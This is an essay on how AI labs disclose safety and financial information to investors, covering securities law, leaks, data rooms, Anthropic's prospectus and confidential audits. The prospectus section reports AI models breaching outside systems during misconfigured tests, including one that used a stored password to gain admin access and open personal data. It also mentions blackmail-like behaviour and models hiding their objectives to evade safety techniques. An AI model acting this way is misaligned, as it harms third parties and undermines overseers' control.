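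Investors quickly began backing both OpenAI and Anthropic. Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to do so, asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei for permission, according to a person who spoke to the New York Times. By February 2026, Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, both OpenAI investors, were expected to join Anthropic's next round, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026). Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* reported that at least a dozen of OpenAI's venture investors now also backed Anthropic. Ethan Choi, a partner at the OpenAI investor Khosla Ventures, told the Los Angeles Times that "some VC firms have lowered the bar for conflicts".

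An investor in two labs is more likely to leak one lab's secrets to the other through carelessness than on purpose, since it would be foolish to deliberately harm a company it partly owns. For example, a partner who has read Anthropic's incident report might ask OpenAI's managers an oddly specific question about their monitoring, and the managers would learn something from the question alone.

The incentives are a bit different for safety information than for product plans. An investor who owns shares in two labs loses money if either has a disaster. If one lab finds that a training method teaches models to hide their mistakes, the investor would benefit from the other lab hearing about it. The first lab might still see this as a leak, although the public would probably be better off.

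### What OpenAI asked of its investors in 2024

OpenAI tried to deal with this problem in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion. Hu, Tong and Cai (2024) reported in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* that the company asked investors in the round not to back five rivals: the AI model developers Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, and the search companies Perplexity and Glean. The request wasn't legally binding and didn't cover existing investments. Fidelity, for example, had invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

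Accounts differ on how much pressure OpenAI applied. A person quoted by Futurism told the Financial Times that OpenAI offered investors a share of the round but wanted a commitment not to back its competitors. A source told The Information that investors had no contractual duty to comply and would face no punishment if they didn't. One investor who had put in a large sum told the same outlet that OpenAI's objection alone wouldn't stop them from backing a rival.

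In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk and xAI asked the court to ban what they called a "fund no competitors" edict. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes a declaration in which Altman denied that investors had to give up investing in rivals to invest in OpenAI. He said OpenAI told certain investors who would receive ongoing confidential information that it would have to end their access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. He said he understood this to be standard in the industry.

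The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused the ban. She gave the press reports little weight because newspaper articles are hearsay, and xAI admitted that it couldn't produce a declaration from even one investor. She didn't decide which account was true. Altman gave his in a formal statement to a court, but he has an obvious interest in the matter, and the newspapers' sources are anonymous. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because an investor who hears "you will lose access if you back xAI" from a company that decides who gets into the round could easily take it as an instruction.

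OpenAI's lawyers argued that key investors are more helpful when they can see sensitive information, and that an investor closely involved with a competitor could misuse it. The argument is reasonable, and the rule Altman described is narrower than a ban on backing rivals, but the rule has some gaps. The order doesn't define "non-passive". A board seat presumably counts and a small stake with no special rights presumably doesn't, but a large stake without a board seat is harder to classify. Cutting off access also doesn't protect the information in documents an investor has already read.

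The rule hasn't stopped investors from backing both companies, as at least 95 now do. Most of those stakes may be passive, or many of the investors may never have had access to lose. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI has ever revoked an investor's access.

### Shareholders that build competing models

A shareholder that trains its own models can use a lab's secrets directly, while a venture fund can hurt the lab only by passing them to someone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

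Microsoft's history with OpenAI shows how close such a shareholder can get to a lab. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies from March 2018 to March 2023. From November 2023 to July 2024, a Microsoft employee, Deannah Templeton, had a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which normally allows the holder to attend meetings and read the board's papers. Musk and xAI argued that these arrangements broke a US law against one person serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim because both people had left before the plaintiffs raised it, so the court never examined whether sensitive information had reached Microsoft.

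The observer seat also shows that voting rights are a poor guide to what a shareholder knows. Google and Amazon hold non-voting Anthropic shares, according to thezvi. That limits their power over the company but doesn't by itself stop anyone from showing them a document. They also learn things as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, and a company selling that much computing power can probably tell when a customer is training a large model.

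These contracts also give the cloud companies a reason not to misuse the labs' information. Google would risk losing a $111 billion customer and being sued, all for a test method that its own researchers might work out anyway. But information could still spread inside Google without anyone planning to steal it. The team managing the investment could pass a document to the team training the next model because someone there seemed the right person to judge it.

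### What has leaked so far

Information that labs give investors has reached the press. On 18 September 2026 the Financial Times reported OpenAI's forecasts from a company presentation it had seen. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030 and to spend about $856 billion on computing by the end of that period. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compared the computing forecast with the figure of $600 billion that OpenAI had given investors in February.

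If anything, the evidence suggests that someone other than an investor leaked these figures. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Sees Burning Through $278 Billion by 2030* cites a person who said the figures came from a July presentation about a computing deal. A supplier, a lender, a banker or an OpenAI employee could have shown the presentation to the newspaper.

Anthropic's figures leaked too. The Wall Street Journal saw the company's draft prospectus before it was public and reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it an accounting effect of the company's rising value. Bloomberg reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, according to thezvi. The Greek business site newmoney, in *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, put revenue for the first nine months at more than $33 billion and said the number came partly from information Anthropic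 had recently shared with investors. That report is the clearest of the cases because it involves material investors had received, but it still doesn't identify the source. Bankers and lawyers also handle such figures, and companies sometimes leak flattering numbers on purpose.

All of these leaks involved financial information. There seems to be no publicly documented case of a lab's safety records or technical secrets leaking through an investor.

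That is only weak evidence that investors can keep such secrets. Labs appear to give them few detailed safety documents, so there may have been little to leak. A rival that obtained a test method would also keep quiet, so the lab might never find out. Leaked revenue figures are among the easiest secrets to notice, since they are short, anyone can understand them, and newspapers print them. A one-line account of a safety incident has the same qualities, so it would probably leak in much the same way, unlike a set of test questions.

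The known thefts of AI companies' technical secrets involve employees and intruders. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, which he had copied to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that outsiders could pressure employees into sharing sensitive data, according to CBS News.

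Two cases are too few to generalize from, and people are more likely to hear about a theft that ends in a trial. But the cases fit the common-sense expectation that someone who wants a lab's technical secrets will look where the lab keeps the full files. A memo for investors is a poor substitute unless it includes those files.

### Confidentiality agreements and data rooms

A lab's first protection is the confidentiality agreement, but the lab can enforce it only if it can prove who talked. It has a fair chance of finding the leaker among five recipients but probably very little chance among 210, and a journalist won't name a source. A sovereign fund may be especially hard to sue, because states have some immunity in foreign courts. The agreement also can't stop an honest investor from learning that a certain kind of test works badly and remembering it in every later meeting.

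Most large deals also use a data room, a secure website where the company uploads its documents and decides who can open each one. In a tiered data room, a lab could let every investor see a two-page summary, the lead investor see the full incident report, and only a couple of named experts see the test methods. It could leave out the plan of the systems that hold the weights, since hardly any investor needs it.

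Tiered access works well when the lab sorts the documents honestly, but it also makes it easy to hide an embarrassing report in the tier that almost nobody can open. Small investors then have to rely on the lead investor, which may already own a lot of the company and want the new round to succeed.

In a view-only room, readers can't download or print anything, and the site records which pages each person opened and for how long. This prevents the most common accident, an email forwarded to the wrong person. But someone can still photograph the screen with a phone, and the record would show only that they had read the page, like everyone else. The room is also a tempting target for hackers because it holds the lab's most sensitive investor documents in one place.

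### Marked copies

A lab can mark each recipient's copy of a document, either with a visible name across the page or with something hidden, such as small changes in spacing or wording. If a copy turns up in public, the lab can tell whose it was. The main benefit is probably deterrence, because recipients who know about the marks will be more careful.

Marks that identify each investor's copy help only if the lab sees the leaked copy, and a rival would never publish its copy. The Financial Times reported the figures in OpenAI's presentation, and a mark in the layout is lost when a newspaper prints only the numbers. The lab could vary the numbers in each copy, but giving investors false figures would be far worse than the leak. A careful leaker can also retype the text, have an AI model rephrase it, or compare two copies to find the differences.

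### Clean teams

Companies planning to merge with a competitor often use clean teams, because antitrust law limits what they may tell each other before the deal closes. For a shareholder like Google, a clean team might be two people from its investment side and an outside lawyer. They would read the lab's safety documents, tell Google's managers whether the investment still looked sound, and stay away from work on Google's own models for a year or two.

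A clean team works better than any of the other controls when the shareholder is a rival, because it separates the people who see the lab's information from the people who could use it. But the people at Google who can best judge a test for dangerous capabilities are probably the ones who run such tests on Gemini. Putting them on the clean team would take them away from that work, and without them the team may not understand what it reads. The lab also can't check that everyone at Google follows the rules, so it would have to trust Google or insist on a team entirely of outsiders.

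### One adviser for all the investors

The 30 firms could jointly hire one technical adviser instead of each hiring their own experts. A team of five would read the full documents, question the lab's staff, and report to everyone in the round. At the invented 1% risk per reader, the chance that the full text leaks would be about 5%, compared with 87% for 200 readers. The lab would also have to answer the same questions only once.

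The adviser's report would still go to every investor and might well leak, so it could contain only what the lab could stand to see in a newspaper. A sentence like "the lab's monitoring missed the incident for nine days" would probably meet resistance from the lab, even though it would help investors a lot and attackers only a little, at least once the lab had fixed the problem.

A shared adviser also concentrates the risk of error. If 30 experts look at a test, one of them may notice that the questions were too easy, but if the investors rely on one adviser who misses this, they all miss it. The investors would also have to agree on whom to hire, and there are few candidates whom every lab and fund would trust. An adviser who checks several labs would get better at the job but would also know several labs' secrets, which is a danger with outside auditors too.

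Hiring a shared adviser works best in a private round, where a limited number of investors can split the bill and sign the same agreement. Anthropic's public shareholders can't do that as a group. Its largest holders could still try to hire an adviser together. Unless that adviser agreed to keep the information confidential, though, Regulation FD, a US rule against tipping off selected investors, would restrict what Anthropic could share.

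## What the law makes a lab tell investors and lets it withhold

US securities law requires much less disclosure from a private lab than from a listed one. A private lab has to tell its investors almost nothing about safety, but what it does tell them can't be misleading. A listed lab has to disclose its main risks and some of its incidents, but it can leave out nearly all the technical detail. Neither can use a trade secret as an excuse for misleading investors.

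### Silence and half-truths in private sales

A company that sells shares to the US public has to register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and then publish regular reports. Private labs avoid both duties by selling to accredited investors, meaning institutions and wealthy people who are legally presumed able to protect their own interests.

A private company must also start reporting if it has too many shareholders, but in 2012 Congress raised the limit from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who aren't accredited investors. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, point out that a pooled investment vehicle counts as one shareholder and that employees who received stock as pay don't count at all. OpenAI, with roughly 230 investors, is therefore far below the limit. The researchers want regulators to count the people inside each pooled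 vehicle and to cap how much a company can raise privately before it must register. They suggest a possible lifetime cap of $1 billion, while OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion.

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to private sales as well as public ones. It bans making false statements of material fact, and leaving out a material fact if that makes the company's other statements misleading.

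The Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, so even a 2% chance that a lab will have to withdraw its main product could be material. In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court unanimously rejected a cold remedy maker's argument that reports of users losing their sense of smell couldn't matter to investors because there were too few to be statistically significant. It added that drug companies don't have to disclose every such report. A lab would probably struggle to argue that a single alarming test result is too small a sample to matter.

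But a company can sometimes lawfully keep quiet about a material fact. The leading case is *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the fuel's use in shipping. Investors complained that the company had never discussed this threat, though SEC rules arguably required it to. The Supreme Court held unanimously that silence alone, which it called a "pure omission", doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The investors had to identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading. In the Court's analogy, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

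### A lab that calls its testing rigorous

Suppose a private lab raising $10 billion tells investors that its safety testing is rigorous and that every model it sells has passed. Three weeks earlier, its staff discovered that a software bug had caused its test for biological weapons to skip half the questions. When they ran the full test, the lab's best-selling model failed. The lab doesn't tell investors about the failure, because explaining it would reveal how the test works.

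The statement that every model has passed is a half-truth, because the best-selling model passed a test that the lab knew was broken. The failure is almost certainly material too, since the lab might have to restrict the product that brings in most of its money.

If the lab had said only that its testing was "rigorous", the investors would have a weaker case. Courts often dismiss vague praise as "puffery" that no sensible investor relies on. The lab could also argue that the word was an opinion. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut the basis an investor would expect it to have. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An investor who hears "rigorous" would presumably assume that the lab had not just found that its most important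 test was broken. *Omnicare* concerned registered offerings, but lower courts have also applied its reasoning in Rule 10b-5 cases.

The investors would still have to prove that the lab misled them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement and that they lost money as a result. Proving knowledge or recklessness could be difficult if the testers knew about the failure but the executives who spoke to investors didn't. In funding contracts, the investor also often agrees that it relied only on the contract's written promises, which may weaken a claim based on a presentation.

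Trade-secret status would not excuse the omission. Rule 10b-5 has no exception for trade secrets, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was. Some courts had treated early merger talks as immaterial because companies need to keep them secret. The Supreme Court said the need for secrecy doesn't affect whether information is important to investors. Basic was allowed to decline to comment, but not to deny the talks.

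The lab in the example could have said, "One of our released models recently failed an important safety test, and we are deciding what to do." A rival would learn nothing from this about the test questions or the scoring. The statement might well shrink the funding round, but trade-secret law isn't meant to prevent that.

The lab could also have said nothing about its testing, and after *Macquarie* a cautious lawyer might well recommend this. The rule therefore gives a private lab a reason to say less about safety. Investors can counter this by asking for a promise in the contract, for example that no model on sale has failed a test for dangerous capabilities. A lead investor putting in a billion dollars has a decent chance of getting one, but someone investing through a pooled vehicle has very little chance.

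### What a listed lab has to publish

Even a listed company has no general duty to publish every material fact as soon as it learns of it. The SEC's rules list what the company must cover in its prospectus and regular reports, and which events it must announce between reports. The rules don't mention failed safety tests by name.

The most relevant part of a prospectus or annual report is usually the "risk factors" section, where the company must explain what makes its shares risky. The SEC discourages generic warnings that could apply to any company, and asks for a short summary if the section is longer than 15 pages. A lab can describe nearly any risk without giving away a secret. For example, it can warn that thieves may copy its model weights without describing how it protects the weights.

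Shareholders may be able to sue a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after the event has happened. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. The Ninth Circuit allowed a shareholder suit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. In 2023 the same court allowed claims that Facebook had warned of possible data misuse when it knew that misuse had already occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling but dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding it. A lab that warns that its agents "could" break into someone else's computers therefore has good reason to disclose any break-in that has already happened.

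A lab also takes a bigger legal risk by staying silent in the prospectus for a public offering than in a pitch to private investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required it to include, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. *Macquarie* did not change this liability.

Between regular reports, listed companies announce important events on Form 8-K. In 2023, the SEC added Item 1.05 to the form, which requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident, but this could still take weeks. The report covers the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business.

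Item 1.05 is already a compromise between informing investors and protecting security. The company can leave out technical information about its systems, its weaknesses and its planned response if disclosing it would hamper that response. If the US Attorney General finds that a report would seriously endanger national security or public safety, the company can delay it by up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend the delay by up to another 30 days, and in extraordinary national-security cases by up to 60 more. Any further delay requires the SEC's permission.

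If someone stole a listed lab's model weights, the lab would almost certainly have to consider an Item 1.05 report. But the item defines an incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information. If a lab's agent uses an open internet connection to break into another company's computers, the other company has clearly suffered a cybersecurity incident, but it is less clear that the lab has. A model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities falls outside the item. The lab could report either event under Item 8.01, which covers other events, but it would not have to.

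Companies must also file their most important contracts as exhibits, and the SEC lets them black out parts without asking first. The hidden terms must be immaterial as well as confidential, the company has to mark where it removed text, and SEC staff can ask for the full version. A lab could probably black out the security procedures in a cloud contract this way, but it couldn't hide a material term just because the term was a trade secret. Investors learn little about safety from these exhibits, because a lab doesn't have to file its test reports or incident logs.

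### Shareholders who know too much to trade

Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") generally requires a listed company that tells something material to a fund manager, or to a shareholder who is likely to trade, to tell the public at the same time. If the company reveals the information by accident, it must publish it promptly. OpenAI doesn't have to follow this rule while it remains private.

The rule doesn't apply when the recipient expressly agrees to keep the information confidential or already owes the company a duty of confidence, as its lawyers do. Anthropic could therefore show a large shareholder an unpublished incident report if the shareholder first signed an NDA.

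The shareholder might not want to see it, because anyone who agrees to keep material information confidential and then trades on it risks breaking the law on insider trading. The best-known case involved the billionaire Mark Cuban. In 2004 the search company Mamma.com told him confidentially that it was about to sell new shares, which was likely to push down the price. According to the SEC, he replied, "Well, now I'm screwed. I can't sell." He sold all his shares within hours and avoided a loss of about $750,000. A trial judge dismissed the SEC's case because a promise to keep a secret isn't necessarily a promise not to trade, but an appeals court revived it. In 2013 a jury cleared Cuban. The case left some doubt about what an investor has to promise before it loses the right to trade, and few large funds would want to risk a lawsuit over the question.

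Investors who accept secrets from a listed company usually agree not to trade until the company publishes the information or it stops mattering. That works for a merger, which the company will announce within weeks. It works less well for trade secrets because the owner hopes to keep them secret forever.

A lab can probably tell an investor about its test methods, such as how it words its questions, without stopping the investor from trading, because those details are unlikely to move the share price. The test result is far more likely to move it, so the bare conclusion, which would usually help a rival least, is also the information most likely to stop an investor from trading. A lab that wants its shareholders to know about a bad result and still be free to trade has little choice but to make the result public.

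### What companies report about AI on Form 8-K

Companies tend to use Form 8-K for good news about AI. Strauss and his colleagues at the Social Science Research Council, a US research organisation, collected 7,856 AI-related filings that 1,741 companies made between 1 November 2022 and 18 September 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to sort the 7,440 filings with enough extractable text by tone. The model rated 66.6% as positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. Most of the filings concerned business deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up.

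The researchers describe about two-thirds of the filings as "overwhelmingly positive", which goes beyond the evidence because their three categories don't distinguish between mildly and overwhelmingly positive filings.

A positive tone also doesn't show that a company hid anything. Companies file many 8-Ks because they signed a contract or published results, and they naturally describe both in positive terms. The researchers would have needed to compare AI filings with filings on other subjects to show that the AI filings are unusually positive, and they would have needed a list of incidents that should have led to a filing to show that companies were concealing any. A small language model may also misread legal prose.

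The sample is also of little use for understanding the frontier labs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private throughout the period. Of the large technology companies, Amazon made 14 of the filings, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9, so the study mostly covers smaller businesses. It is decent evidence that Form 8-K hasn't become a way for investors to learn about AI failures, but we can't learn from it how many failures there were to report.

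The researchers propose a new 8-K item for AI incidents, modelled on the cybersecurity one. A company would have to report any AI failure that had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. They also want a permanent section on AI in annual reports. Their evidence that the cybersecurity rule worked is fairly weak, though they may well be right that companies now report attacks sooner.

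The new item would still miss some of what an investor in a lab wants to know. An agent that escapes during a test and does no damage might have no meaningful effect on the business, even if it shows that the lab can't contain its models. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) argued that stories about a runaway superintelligence don't belong in corporate filings because the real risks come from market competition, but a year later Anthropic included both kinds of risk in its prospectus.

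### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October 2026. A company files this document before it first sells shares to the public, and Anthropic's is the most detailed account of safety risks that a frontier lab has had to give investors under securities law. Boston 25 News counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or about 28%. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own filing to risk factors, or about 15%.

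Much of the section describes what could happen. Anthropic tells investors that its agents might delete data, break into other systems or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. It admits that it may not fully understand why its models behave as they do, and that some have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. A warning that Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* may be more useful to investors. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". Investors should therefore put a bit less weight on good test results Anthropic publishes from now on.

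Anthropic also describes events that have already happened. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four Anthropic models got into live outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic ran the tests with another company, and a mistake left the test environment connected to the internet although the instructions said it shouldn't be. One model, an early version, kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal data.

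Anthropic says it notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other. It then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its training. Separately, it delayed training a new flagship model by more than a month to better protect the weights from theft. It warned that pauses like this could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead.

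At least some of the break-ins that NDTV described as previously undisclosed had probably been made public already. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, and Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

From this, an investor learns what went wrong, roughly how long it lasted, how far one model got and what the company did about it, which is much more than they would learn from a generic warning that "our systems may fail". As with OpenAI's six incidents, it's hard to see how a rival or an attacker would benefit. Anthropic left out the passwords, the prompts and the weaknesses in the outside systems, which investors don't need.

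Investors still can't check most of it. Anthropic didn't name the affected organisations, so nobody can ask them whether the account is complete. The finding that the models hadn't tried to evade oversight comes from Anthropic's own investigation. A 34-hour session could mean that nobody was watching, or that staff were watching a system they believed to be sealed off. Anthropic's list, like OpenAI's, may be incomplete. Outsiders also can't tell whether the month spent protecting the weights made them much safer.

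### Candid, general or both

Nolan thought Anthropic's IPO filing might contain the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company trying to go public. Anthropic tells investors that its product could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of its own staff share the concern, which is an unusual disclosure for a company to make. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes that Anthropic even lists its candour as a risk, warning that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

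The number of pages is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. They have a legal motive, because a company that has warned of a specific danger is harder to sue if that danger occurs. Congress has protected many corporate forecasts from lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded forecasts made in initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore had to rely on a similar but less certain doctrine that judges developed, which gives its lawyers even more reason to be thorough.

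thezvi, who read the filing closely, complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The comparison with Anthropic's own chief executive supports this criticism. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, while the filing's warning is that AI "could" pose such a risk. A company can say that something "could" happen whether the chance is 20% or one in a million.

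Chakravorti objects that the filing covers the harm AI might do to Anthropic's shareholders but not the harm it might do to everyone else. He notes that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. He wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that covers these harms. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so it is hard to fault Anthropic for focusing on them. But Chakravorti also argues that harm to the public can eventually harm shareholders, which seems right for a company that expects lawsuits and new regulation.

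Delaware law already requires something slightly similar of Anthropic, which is incorporated there as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance profit against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has served that purpose, but state law doesn't require an outside party to check the report. Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures on this subject describe effort rather than results.

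The warnings also don't commit Anthropic to anything. The company promises to work towards its purpose of developing AI for humanity's benefit but says it can't assure investors it will succeed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out. A statement that the company paused training in 2026 doesn't oblige it to pause in 2027. Public shareholders also can't vote through a stricter policy against the founders' wishes, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

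The filing still has legal force. Anthropic has made specific factual claims about the four models, and if one of those claims is false in a way that matters, people who bought shares in the offering can sue under Section 11. They can also sue if Anthropic left out a fifth incident that the rules required it to describe. The banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they investigated properly, so at least some outsiders had a strong reason to ask awkward questions, though the public doesn't know what they asked.

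Anthropic updated the filing before the sale. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) cites figures that were too recent for the October version, including third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Reporters took the page counts and incident descriptions from the October version, and the final prospectus may differ. An investor checking exact wording needs the final version, which companies file once they have set the price. NDTV reports that the risk section was already longer in October than in the confidential draft Reuters had seen earlier.

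### Redactions under state AI laws

State transparency laws give investors another source of safety information, although legislators wrote them for the general public. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers that train the largest models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new model. These requirements also apply to private labs, so OpenAI's investors get some safety information that the SEC's rules don't give them.

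The law lets developers redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published document, they must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years. AB 2013, which xAI is fighting, lacks this exception for redactions.

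Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, criticised this approach shortly before California passed its law, when New York, Michigan and Illinois were considering similar bills. He worried that the exception could let labs withhold most of what the law was meant to make them disclose. For example, a lab might invent an efficient safety test that a competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. The lab could then lawfully redact the entire procedure, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

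Hattingh's other worry was that labs would redact information that only might be a trade secret. Usually nobody finds out whether a claim is valid until a court examines it, and the bills had no process for forcing a decision. They also set no standard for a sufficient justification, so "we removed this section to protect a proprietary method" might well be enough. SB 53's five-year rule helps a little because it preserves evidence that the state's attorney general could demand in an investigation, but it doesn't require anyone to check the redactions routinely.

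The other states' bills went further in some respects. All three would have let officials ask for the unredacted document but wouldn't have required them to. Illinois and Michigan would also have made developers hire an outside auditor every year. Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed trade-secret claim. New York has since passed a version of its bill, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

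Hattingh proposes two changes. A developer shouldn't be able to use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, although it could still redact the same passage if publication would be dangerous. Developers should also have to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already work somewhat like this, and let members of the public ask for a challenge. The first change would probably annoy the labs more, since it would sometimes make them publish real secrets. Hattingh argues that states should adopt that change early because of the Takings Clause. If states promise labs that their secrets are always safe, the labs can later argue that they invested relying on that promise.

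SB 53 has a second gap for investors. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised summaries. An investor could therefore learn that the industry had, say, nine incidents without learning whether any happened at the lab it invested in.

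SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The largest developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every six and a half minutes, based on the annual revenue rate of $81 billion that The Business Times reports for the end of October. Securities lawsuits can cost far more, and a lab can't defend against one by showing that California allowed a redaction. If a lab redacts a failed test under SB 53 and then tells investors that its models passed every test, it has still told them a half-truth.

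## How an audit works when the evidence stays confidential

An outside auditor reads the lab's confidential evidence and tells investors whether it supports the lab's claim, without passing the evidence on. Shareholders already accept this arrangement for company accounts, where they never see the underlying invoices and bank records. An audit is meant to catch a misleading claim earlier than a lawsuit would, since investors can usually sue only after the truth has come out some other way.

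### From a claim to a signed conclusion

In the earlier example, a lab told investors that every model it sold had passed its safety tests, but a software bug had made its biological weapons test skip half the questions. Suppose the investors had insisted on an audit before they put in their $10 billion.

The auditor would start by making the claim specific enough to check. "Every model" might or might not include a version built for one government customer, and "passed" means little without a defined passing score.

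The lab and the auditor would then agree on the audit's scope and criteria, the standards the evidence has to meet. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the leading labs, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has no generally accepted criteria yet. They suggest drawing on regulations, industry standards and the lab's own commitments. A lab with undemanding commitments could do well in an audit that relied mostly on those commitments.

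Next, the auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement and get access to the evidence, perhaps at the lab's offices or on laptops that the lab monitors. It would read the test logs, rerun some of the questions and interview the people who ran the test. It would find that the logs contain answers to only half the questions. An auditor who saw only the lab's summary would probably miss this.

The lab might dispute the finding, for example by arguing that the skipped questions duplicated others. Brundage and colleagues want labs to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. They would have an independent mediator handle disputes about access. If a lab refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should count the refusal against it.

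Finally, the auditor would sign a conclusion stating what it examined, what it found and how confident it is. The lab's board would get the full report, and outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. The investors would learn that the lab's best-selling model had failed a test for biological weapons, but the test questions, the model's answers and the logs would stay with the lab.

Labs change their models and safety filters so often that Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when any of them changes. An investor who plans to hold shares for five years therefore gets fairly little from a single audit at the time of purchase.

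### Audits, tests and advice

An outside test of one model can show that the model won't explain how to make a nerve agent, but not whether the lab has a more dangerous model in-house or whether managers ignore bad results.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one part. The auditor might examine the best-behaved product and miss a riskier internal one. The lab might loosen a filter after the test. Several safe components might become dangerous when the lab combines them. A lab might also protect its public product well but its model weights badly, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor approved.

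The proposed audit covers the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. It examines deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. This scope suits investors better than an audit of a single model would, because they buy a share of the whole company, but it also requires the lab to open many more of its files.

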